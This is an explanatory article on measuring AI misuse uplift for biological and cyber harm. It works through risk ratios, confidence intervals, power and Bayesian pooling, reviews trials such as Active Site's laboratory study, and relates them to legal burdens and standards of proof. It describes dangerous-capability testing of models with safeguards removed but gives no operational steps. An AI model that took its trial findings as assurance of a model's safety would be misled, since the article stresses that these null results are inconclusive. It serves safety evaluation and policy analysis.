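# Statistical significance, trial power and legal standards of proof for AI misuse uplift

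## What are misuse uplift, statistical significance and a standard of proof?

Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause serious harm that comes from access to an AI model, compared with what other available tools allow. A model that only repeats what any search engine would turn up gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. AI developers have made safety commitments based on uplift, but two quoted in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) use phrases that don't specify an amount. OpenAI undertook to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic undertook to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

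Researchers measure uplift with uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. Most of these trials are small, and their results are imprecise. Judges, juries and regulators who rely on them must still reach a decision, using rules of proof developed for quite different disputes.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines for these experiments, collects the conflicting uses. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute uses the word to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, which compares models rather than people's performance. A court that read "no uplift" in a company's document would first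 have to work out which meaning the company intended.

### A trial with round numbers

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with no relevant training and give them a safe task that stands in for a harmful one. They randomly assign 100 people to a control group, which may use the internet, and 100 to a model group, which may use the internet and an AI model. Graders who do not know which group each person was in then apply a success criterion that the researchers fixed in advance. The control group has 10 successes and the model group has 15. These figures are invented, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 153 novices.

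Random assignment lets the researchers draw conclusions about cause. If the volunteers had picked their own groups, the keener ones might have picked the model, and that group would then have done better even if the model were useless. Randomization leaves chance as the only other explanation for a difference, provided the groups stay separate. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines now build AI into their results. Either one helps the control group and shrinks the measured difference, so a trial can show little uplift because its control group also used AI.

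Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. That matters for understanding how people and models work together, but the two groups are enough to measure what access adds to a person's ability.

### Risk ratio, confidence interval and p-value

The success rate was 15% with the model and 10% without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio, 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this ratio as the main measure of uplift because it has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks. The ratio is unreliable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that calls for the highest scrutiny. But one success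 with the model and none without it, in groups of 100, also gives an infinite ratio, even though a single success is very weak evidence.

How far might 1.5 be from the truth? A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repeated trials, covers the true effect 95% of the time. The usual method for a risk ratio works with logarithms. The standard error, which is the likely size of the chance error in the logarithm of the ratio, is

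√(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) ≈ 0.383.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5. It runs from −0.345 to 1.156, which converts to a risk ratio between 0.71 and 3.18. So the data are compatible with a model that makes people nearly 30% less likely to succeed, one that has no effect, and one that triples their chances.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the procedure would produce intervals containing the true ratio over many trials. It is not the probability that the true ratio lies between 0.71 and 3.18. Kaye and Stern (2025) explain this error in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, and cite published opinions in which judges have made it. Stating such a probability requires a credible interval, a range that contains the true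 effect with a stated probability given the data, a statistical model and a prior. The prior describes how likely each size of effect seemed before the trial.

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the model made no difference. For the invented trial, a standard large-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.29, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in roughly three trials out of ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about 0.39. Researchers who care only about increases can count only gaps in that direction, which lowers the large-sample figure to 0.14. Kaye and Stern think the advantage of doing so is mostly illusory, as long as everyone can see which version the researchers used.

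A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%. The invented trial's p-value is above that level on all of these calculations, so the trial produced a null result. Kaye and Stern stress that the 5% level is only a convention.

A p-value also depends on the size of the trial, not just the size of the effect. If a trial ten times larger found the same success rates, with 100 successes in 1,000 against 150 in 1,000, the risk ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would narrow to between 1.18 and 1.90 and the p-value would drop below 0.001. Suppose a regulator cares only about models that at least double a person's chances of success. The smallest uplift that matters, here a risk ratio of 2, is called the margin. The large trial found statistically significant uplift, but its interval lies wholly below the margin. The small trial found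 no significant uplift, but its interval extends well past the margin. A regulator who looked only at significance would worry about the large trial, although only the small one leaves open an uplift that matters.

Even well-trained people get these terms wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians. They found persistent misreadings in every group, including the belief that a p-value is the probability that a hypothesis is true. Presenting confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high. The review excluded studies of laypeople, so it gives no estimate for jurors, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

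### Two errors, and power

An uplift trial can go wrong by chance in two ways. It can show significant uplift when the model makes no difference (a false positive, or Type I error), or fail to detect real uplift (a false negative, or Type II error). The significance level controls only false positives. If researchers ran many trials of useless models and tested each at the 5% level, about 5% of the results would be significant, and half of those would appear to show that the model made people perform worse.

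A trial's power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. Higher power means a lower chance of a false negative. The effect size must be stated because the same trial is more likely to detect a large effect than a small one. The table gives the power of the invented trial, with 100 people in each group, a 10% success rate in the control group and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

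| True success rate with the model | True risk ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | about 19% |
| 20% | 2 | about 51% |
| 30% | 3 | about 95% |

If the model raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, a trial of this size will miss the effect about four times in five. Raising the power to 80% would take nearly 700 people in each group. A trial is underpowered when it has low power to detect an effect that would matter. Kaye and Stern write that a null result from a low-power study is better called "inconclusive rather than negative", but they accept that when power is high, a null result can be persuasive evidence that any effect is small. A null result from the invented trial would be quite good evidence against a tripling of the success rate, but poor evidence against any much smaller increase.

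Researchers disagree about which error to guard against first. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prioritizes avoiding false negatives, because it considers missing a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold worse than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more concerned with false positives and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, arguing that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Meeting both demands requires larger trials, because a stricter significance level reduces power. At the 0.005 level, the invented trial's power to detect a rise from 10% to 15% falls from about 19% to about 4%.

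*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on the development of a trial protocol, argues that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies because nobody yet uses them for a go/no-go decision, and that a rich description of how people work with the model is worth more. That is a fair position for researchers who are still learning what novices do with a chatbot, but it is much less help to a judge, who does have to make a go/no-go decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally advises that reports be clear about what an experiment does and does not have the power to show, which seems the least that a legal reader needs.

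### Burden and standard of proof

Researchers with an inconclusive trial can publish it and plan a bigger one, but a judge has to rule for one side. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) is unrelated to AI but illustrates both rules. Sales representatives sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime. The company argued that they were outside salesmen, whom the overtime law exempts. Under that law, the employer must prove that an exemption applies. The trial judge required clear and convincing evidence, found that the company had not supplied it, and ordered the company to pay. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this standard was too high and sent the case back for the lower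 court to decide whether the company would also lose under the ordinary standard.

The ordinary standard in United States civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which lawyers often describe as requiring that the claim be highly probable. The highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, applies in criminal cases.

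The classic account of why there are three standards of proof comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a state mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The trial judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him. Addington argued that the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought that a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough.

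The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard after considering who should bear the risk of a mistake. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants" and to show how much importance society attaches to the decision. Society has little stake in who wins a private dispute over money, so under a preponderance standard the two sides share the risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The Court considered indefinite confinement too serious for the two sides to share the risk equally.

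The Court had two reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It thought a wrongful commitment was easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, since doctors and family keep watching the patient. It also thought psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, in which case people who needed treatment would go without it. The second reason is relevant to any field where the evidence is weak, because the Court let the limits of what anyone could prove influence how much proof it required.

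The Court also acknowledged that it had no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three standards, and it suspected that the middle one was the least well understood. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the Court limited the higher civil standards to cases where a statute or the Constitution requires one, and to uncommon cases, such as when the government takes unusual coercive action against an individual, for example by revoking citizenship.

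### Admissibility and sufficiency

Before anyone weighs an uplift trial against a standard of proof, a judge may have to decide whether it is admissible, meaning whether the jury can hear about it. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, and under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the judge checks that the expert's method is scientifically sound and fits the issue in dispute. *New manual on scientific evidence offers updated Rule 702 roadmap for courts*, a briefing by the law firm Dechert on the manual that contains Kaye and Stern's chapter, advises lawyers to learn the new edition because judges are likely to consult it for these rulings, which can decide a case.

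Admitted evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could rely on it to find for the side with the burden of proof. If it is insufficient, the judge can end the case without a trial. According to Kaye and Stern, a suitably designed statistical study that addresses a relevant issue will generally be admissible, and the parties often dispute its weight or sufficiency.

Statistical significance does not settle either question, as two of Kaye and Stern's examples show. In an age discrimination case against Boeing, the p-value was 1 in 50,000, but the hiring shortfall was only about 50 people out of nearly 7,300, and the evidence was not enough to get the plaintiffs to trial. In an antitrust case over urethane, a judge admitted findings with p-values of 7.2% and 19.2%. Kaye and Stern are uneasy about such rulings. They accept that p-values are more informative than the label "significant", but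 argue that a very large one can justify excluding a study as well as giving it little weight.

### Why a significance level is not a standard of proof

Significance levels and standards of proof both concern the risk of error, and people regularly try to convert one into the other. In *Giles v. Wyeth*, a 2007 federal case in Illinois, the plaintiff's evidence had a p-value of 0.15. She conceded that this was three times the usual cut-off, but argued that it represented "85% certainty" and so easily met the preponderance standard. By the same reasoning, the invented trial's one-sided p-value of 0.14 would make uplift 86% certain.

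The conversion fails because a p-value is calculated by assuming that the model makes no difference, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. Kaye and Stern illustrate this error with the U.S. Senate. In 2024, 75 of the 100 senators were men, so a given senator was probably a man, but a given man was almost certainly not a senator. They also reject a more sophisticated proposal to choose the significance level so that false positives and false negatives are equally likely, then treat the result as equivalent to "more likely than not". Both error rates describe how a test behaves when the truth is given, whereas a jury has to reason from the evidence to the truth.

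How much the direction matters depends on how plausible uplift was before the trial. Suppose 1,000 models are each put through a trial like the invented one, and half of them raise the success rate from 10% to 15% while the other half do nothing. About 95 of the 500 models that give uplift will show a significant effect, as will about 12 of the 500 that don't, so a significant finding of uplift is right nearly nine times in ten. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 models give uplift. About 19 of those will show a significant effect, along with about 22 of the other 900, so a significant finding is more likely wrong than right. The p-value could be identical in both situations, but the finding would satisfy a preponderance standard on its own only in the first. The same arithmetic applies to null results. In the first situation, a null result lowers the chance of uplift only from 50% to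 about 46%.

A court would weigh the trial alongside other evidence, which might include the model's scores on written tests, specialists' opinions and what people had actually done with the model. In an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the researchers behind the 153-person trial describes trial results as perhaps "first among equals" but wants policymakers to look at the whole portfolio of evidence. The trial's result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Those experts combined the new result with what they already believed, which is close to what a standard of proof requires of a jury. A Bayesian analysis does the same thing with explicit numbers, and Kaye and Stern observe that the probabilities it produces bear directly on the hypotheses that courts care about. They add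 that such analyses have rarely appeared in court outside parentage testing and software for reading mixed DNA samples, and that the answer always depends in part on a subjective prior.

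## What have uplift trials found, and how precise are their results?

Two early studies of misuse uplift, published by OpenAI and RAND in 2024, compared written work on biological threats from people who had a model and people who did not. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Later trials range from ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory to 527 in an Amazon study, and some company trials, such as Reflection's 20-person test of its model Beam, are near the bottom of that range. The later results seem to conflict, because novices who answered biology questions on a computer did several times better with models than without, while novices who did the work in a laboratory rarely succeeded either way.

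### The Active Site laboratory trial

The laboratory result comes from an experiment that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked alone, over up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that used harmless materials and together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The internet group could search and read the web, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported some AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

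An independent statistician did the randomization separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The randomization program took its random numbers from a public source run by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, at times the team had registered beforehand. Anyone can check that nobody repeated the randomization until it gave a favorable split.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under an ID code, and two couriers with no part in the grading mixed the two groups' samples together. The statistician and the analysts also did not know who was in which group until they had written the analysis code.

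Researchers preregister a trial by filing its design and main outcome before they have results, which stops them from picking the most favorable outcome later. Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began, and a detailed analysis plan after it began but before unblinding. The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Secondary endpoints included success on each task after the introductory one.

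The registration named a large-sample test, but the later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. After the trial ended, the team also cut the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies it had given participants made the original level unrealistic. An opposing lawyer would ask about both changes, but the team made them before anyone knew which group they would favor. The lawyer might also ask about funding, because the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the companies behind the models belong to. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

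Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from a cut of about three quarters in a novice's chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. The difference in this primary outcome was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.759).

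Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, so two more successes in the model group would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026), also says that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

### Why a trial of 153 people was underpowered

The team had expected many more successes. Based on pilot work, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, in which case 75 people in each group would give the trial 90% power. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

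When success is rare, power depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. Using the internet group's observed success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares successes per failure, and a risk ratio compares successes per person. At a control rate of 6.6%, these odds ratios correspond to risk ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7, so a trial like this one would fail to detect a near doubling of the success rate almost two times in three.

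The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates, which was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The planners had expected a gain of 21.6 points, far above the top of that interval. A regulator could conclude that mid-2025 models probably enabled no more than about seven extra novices in a hundred to finish the sequence in eight weeks, but could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. Both conclusions come from the same nine successes, so a law that refers to "significant" uplift without specifying an absolute or relative scale leaves room for either reading.

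### Cell culture, and two versions of one result

The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture. Among everyone randomized, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded (68.8%), against 42 of 76 without (55.3%). The risk ratio was 1.25, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62 and a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which covers only the people who followed the trial as designed. This mostly meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of the 64 people left in each group, 51 succeeded with models (79.7%) and 40 without (62.5%). The risk ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63 and a p-value of 0.025.

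The two estimates are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold, so one side in a lawsuit could truthfully call the effect significant while the other truthfully denied it. The full-group estimate deserves more weight because the analysis plan gave it priority and it keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Dropping people for poor attendance can make the groups less comparable if having a model affects who gives up. The numbers dropped were similar, 12 from the internet group and 13 from the model group, which makes a large bias less likely, though still possible.

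Two other choices made significance easier to reach. The tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test of the per-protocol result would give a p-value of about 0.05. The team also tested four secondary endpoints without correcting for multiple tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too conservative because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know about cell culture in particular, but less so for an advocate who searches four results for a significant one. The cell culture result does have some further support, because the model group also succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02). This evidence comes from the same people doing the same task, so it adds less than a second experiment would.

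None of the other secondary results was close to significant. The risk ratio was 0.85 for molecular cloning (interval 0.42 to 1.69), 1.54 for virus production (0.72 to 3.29) and 1.58 for the last task, a laboratory measurement (0.57 to 4.43).

### The later Bayesian estimates

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues analysed the results of all five tasks together. Their Bayesian model treats the effects on different tasks as related but not identical, and allows for some participants being more skilled than others. Results from tasks with many successes therefore help to estimate the effect on tasks with few.

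For the core sequence, this model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task of the same kind, including tasks that were not in the trial, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence moved from below 1 to above 1 without new data because results on most of the individual tasks favored the AI models. The estimated probability of a positive effect was about 78% for the core sequence and 86% for a typical task.

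By coincidence, 2.62 is the upper end of both the confidence interval for completing the core sequence, which is based on nine successes, and the credible interval for a typical task, which is based on the pooled data. The paper's discussion refers to the second interval when it describes an upper bound that excludes effects above 2.6.

The pooled estimates are probably the best single summary of the trial, and three alternative models gave broadly consistent results. But they depend on the assumption that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. A court would also want to know that the authors devised the pooled estimates after the main result came in.

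Hong and colleagues also analyzed partial progress by breaking four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people in the model group than in the control group reached the step. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to show up again at each later step. A Bayesian analysis that took the ordering into account put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

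### The reanalysis of the participants' transcripts

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory skill comes only from practice, so no chatbot could supply it, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, tested these explanations against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

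They concentrated on molecular cloning. Before any lab work, participants had to select the right components from a catalog and pick a suitable method, which needs no manual skill. In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested components and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, about four in five of those who requested the correct components then failed at the lab work.

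The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used an incorrect combination, and four more used the right combination with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on step. Since 12 of them did, the success rate at that step could be as high as 41%, about double what the original coding implied.

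Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written prompts. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. As a rough estimate for this one task, if a better model had guided all 60 people to the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The internet group had 14 successes, so the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85.

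That figure is a guess at what might happen, and it is probably too high. People who chose correctly in 2025 may have been more capable overall, and the reanalysis acknowledges that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. The 41% also comes from the model group alone, so it does not measure uplift. But the reanalysis weakens a common argument drawn from the trial, that low success rates show a manual-skill barrier that better models could not lower.

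### Trials of written and computer-based work

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology knowledge, for example, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts without models.

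The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, appears to be an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper labels the interval that way, and the accuracy rates fit that reading. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. The effect is large on either measure, but 4.16 is not directly comparable with Active Site's risk ratio of 0.79.

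The interval is also narrower than the number of participants might suggest, because many of them answered a series of questions. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the longer coding problems, each either with models or without them. Alternating is a sensible way to cancel out differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, which most people lack.

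In 2025, Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon in up to two days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a comparison of AI developers. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison found no such trial at the six other developers it covered. In its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that its own policy ties to stricter safeguards. It therefore released the model with those safeguards, without first having to prove uplift.

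In a later trial, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a protocol for a specialized virology procedure. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures, errors that would each guarantee the procedure's failure. The trial had 28 participants, and the other five of its 33 entries came from the model working without a person.

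Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet group, but they fell well short of the company's bar for a notable result, an average below 1.8. No participant produced a complete protocol. The bar is set on absolute performance rather than improvement over the control group, so a team of experts could in principle meet it with little help from the model.

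Averages from such small groups are also noisy. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the ten who later used its successor. This probably doesn't mean the successor was a worse model, since the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours, and a couple of weak participants can shift the average of a group of ten.

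Anthropic ran a second exercise, in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a biological catastrophe. Graders did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The exercise had no control group, so it tested whether people with the model could reach a certain level but could not measure how much the model had helped.

### Los Alamos and a trial in another field

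*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the smallest laboratory trial, a Los Alamos pilot. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

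The first-attempt risk ratio is 3, with an interval from about 0.45 to 20 using the method from the invented trial. After two attempts the ratio falls to 1.33, with an interval from about 0.6 to 3.1. With five people in each group, a two-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level gives a significant result only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference. The results are consistent with uplift, as the paper states, but also with a model that halves a novice's chances on the first attempt.

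The pilot's task was too easy, since most of the control group finished it, whereas Active Site's core sequence was too hard. It is hard to measure uplift with either kind of task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had both problems. RAND ran it for the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) between September 2025 and January 2026. It randomized 157 people, half with AI tools and half without, on three simulated cyberattacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder two. On the easiest, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Aguirre and colleagues describe the estimates for completing whole attacks as generally not significant.

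In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, so their results reflect models with working safeguards. Active Site's results reflect models with some safeguards removed. A legal claim about a product on sale would need a different trial from a claim about what a stolen or modified model could do.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Endpoint | Estimate | 95% interval or significance |
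|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models and internet v. internet | All three core laboratory tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Same, everyone randomized | 153 novices | Same | Cell culture | Risk ratio 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Same, per protocol | 128 novices | Same | Cell culture | Risk ratio 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| Same, Bayesian | 153 novices | Same | Core sequence | Risk ratio 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) |
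| Same, Bayesian | 153 novices | Same | Typical laboratory task | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 and internet v. internet | Whole procedure, first attempt | Risk ratio 3 | About 0.45 to 20, from the counts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Models and internet v. internet | Accuracy on computer-based problems | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
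| Anthropic | 28 biologists | Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 v. internet | Critical failures in a written protocol | Mean 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview significantly better than internet |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of mixed skill | AI tools v. no AI | Easiest simulated cyberattack | +18 points for novices, +5 for technical people | Estimates generally not significant |

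### Why written and laboratory tasks give different answers

The two largest biology trials in the table both used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between their results.

One explanation is that a model can complete a written task by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In Anthropic's expert trial, the model alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than biologists who had its help. A person in a written trial can succeed by copying a good answer, but in a laboratory they also have to carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that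 some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

The two kinds of trial also differ in who writes the question. Zhang and colleagues gave participants precise problems in technical language, mostly from tests written by specialists. Active Site's novices had only a general goal and had to work out what to ask. Anthropic has argued that a model is more dangerous than a website because it can help in real time when someone gets stuck, but that depends on the person being able to describe the difficulty. As the laboratory trial went on, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, but this may be because struggling participants asked more questions.

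Bad advice also sets people back more in a laboratory than on a test, where one wrong answer loses one mark. The participants who built on the wrong components could lose weeks of work, and failing any of the three core tasks meant failing the primary endpoint.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of task. Models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' performance on well-specified written problems, but their estimated effect on laboratory work was too uncertain to show whether they helped. If a statute or complaint refers to "uplift" without naming the kind of task, each side could rely on the trial that supports its case.

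### What a trial can stand in for

Even the laboratory trials measure only part of a person's ability to cause serious harm. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not test whether they could acquire materials. Participants did separate tasks, some of them simplified, and did not have to combine them into one project. The trial may therefore have missed help that a model could give with planning and purchasing. Participants also avoided some obstacles that might have stopped them with or without a model.

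Other features of the trial probably held the model group back. Participants worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home and had only four hours of training in using models. A determined person would face none of those limits, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

A small average effect on volunteers is compatible with a large effect on a few of them, which matters because a single capable person could cause a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more and found none, but only cell culture had enough successes for this analysis.

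Effects on single tasks can also compound. If a project has three tasks with independent outcomes, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three rises by a factor of about 2.9. A risk ratio of 1.42 could therefore fall below the margin for a single task and still imply uplift above the margin for a whole project. The actual result for the core sequence shows no sign of such compounding, but its interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

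### Models change before results appear

The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, according to METR (2026). The researcher who wrote that account blames a shortage of people who can manage such a project more than a shortage of money, and expects later trials to go faster. But laboratory work, ethics approval and recruitment will still take time.

Companies release new models faster than researchers run and publish trials. During the Active Site trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, the second of these four days before the trial ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. RAND's cyber trial ended in January 2026, and its results appeared in May. In June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced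 threat actors". This is a company's judgment of its own product, not a trial result, but it concerns a model that none of the Active Site participants could have used.

A finding that an older model gave uplift probably holds for a more capable successor too, unless its developer has added better safeguards, but a null result may not. A company that cited the Active Site trial in defense of a 2026 model would have to show that the new model helps novices no more than the old ones did, and the reanalysis of the transcripts is evidence against that.

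## Where would uplift have to be proved, by whom and to what standard?

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether an AI model gives misuse uplift. The question could reach a court through several pending lawsuits and a few statutes. In most of these settings, someone other than the company has the burden of proof. That party often has to prove something other than uplift, such as that the company's account of its own uplift trial was misleading.

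### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

Much of the Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, which for weapons is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

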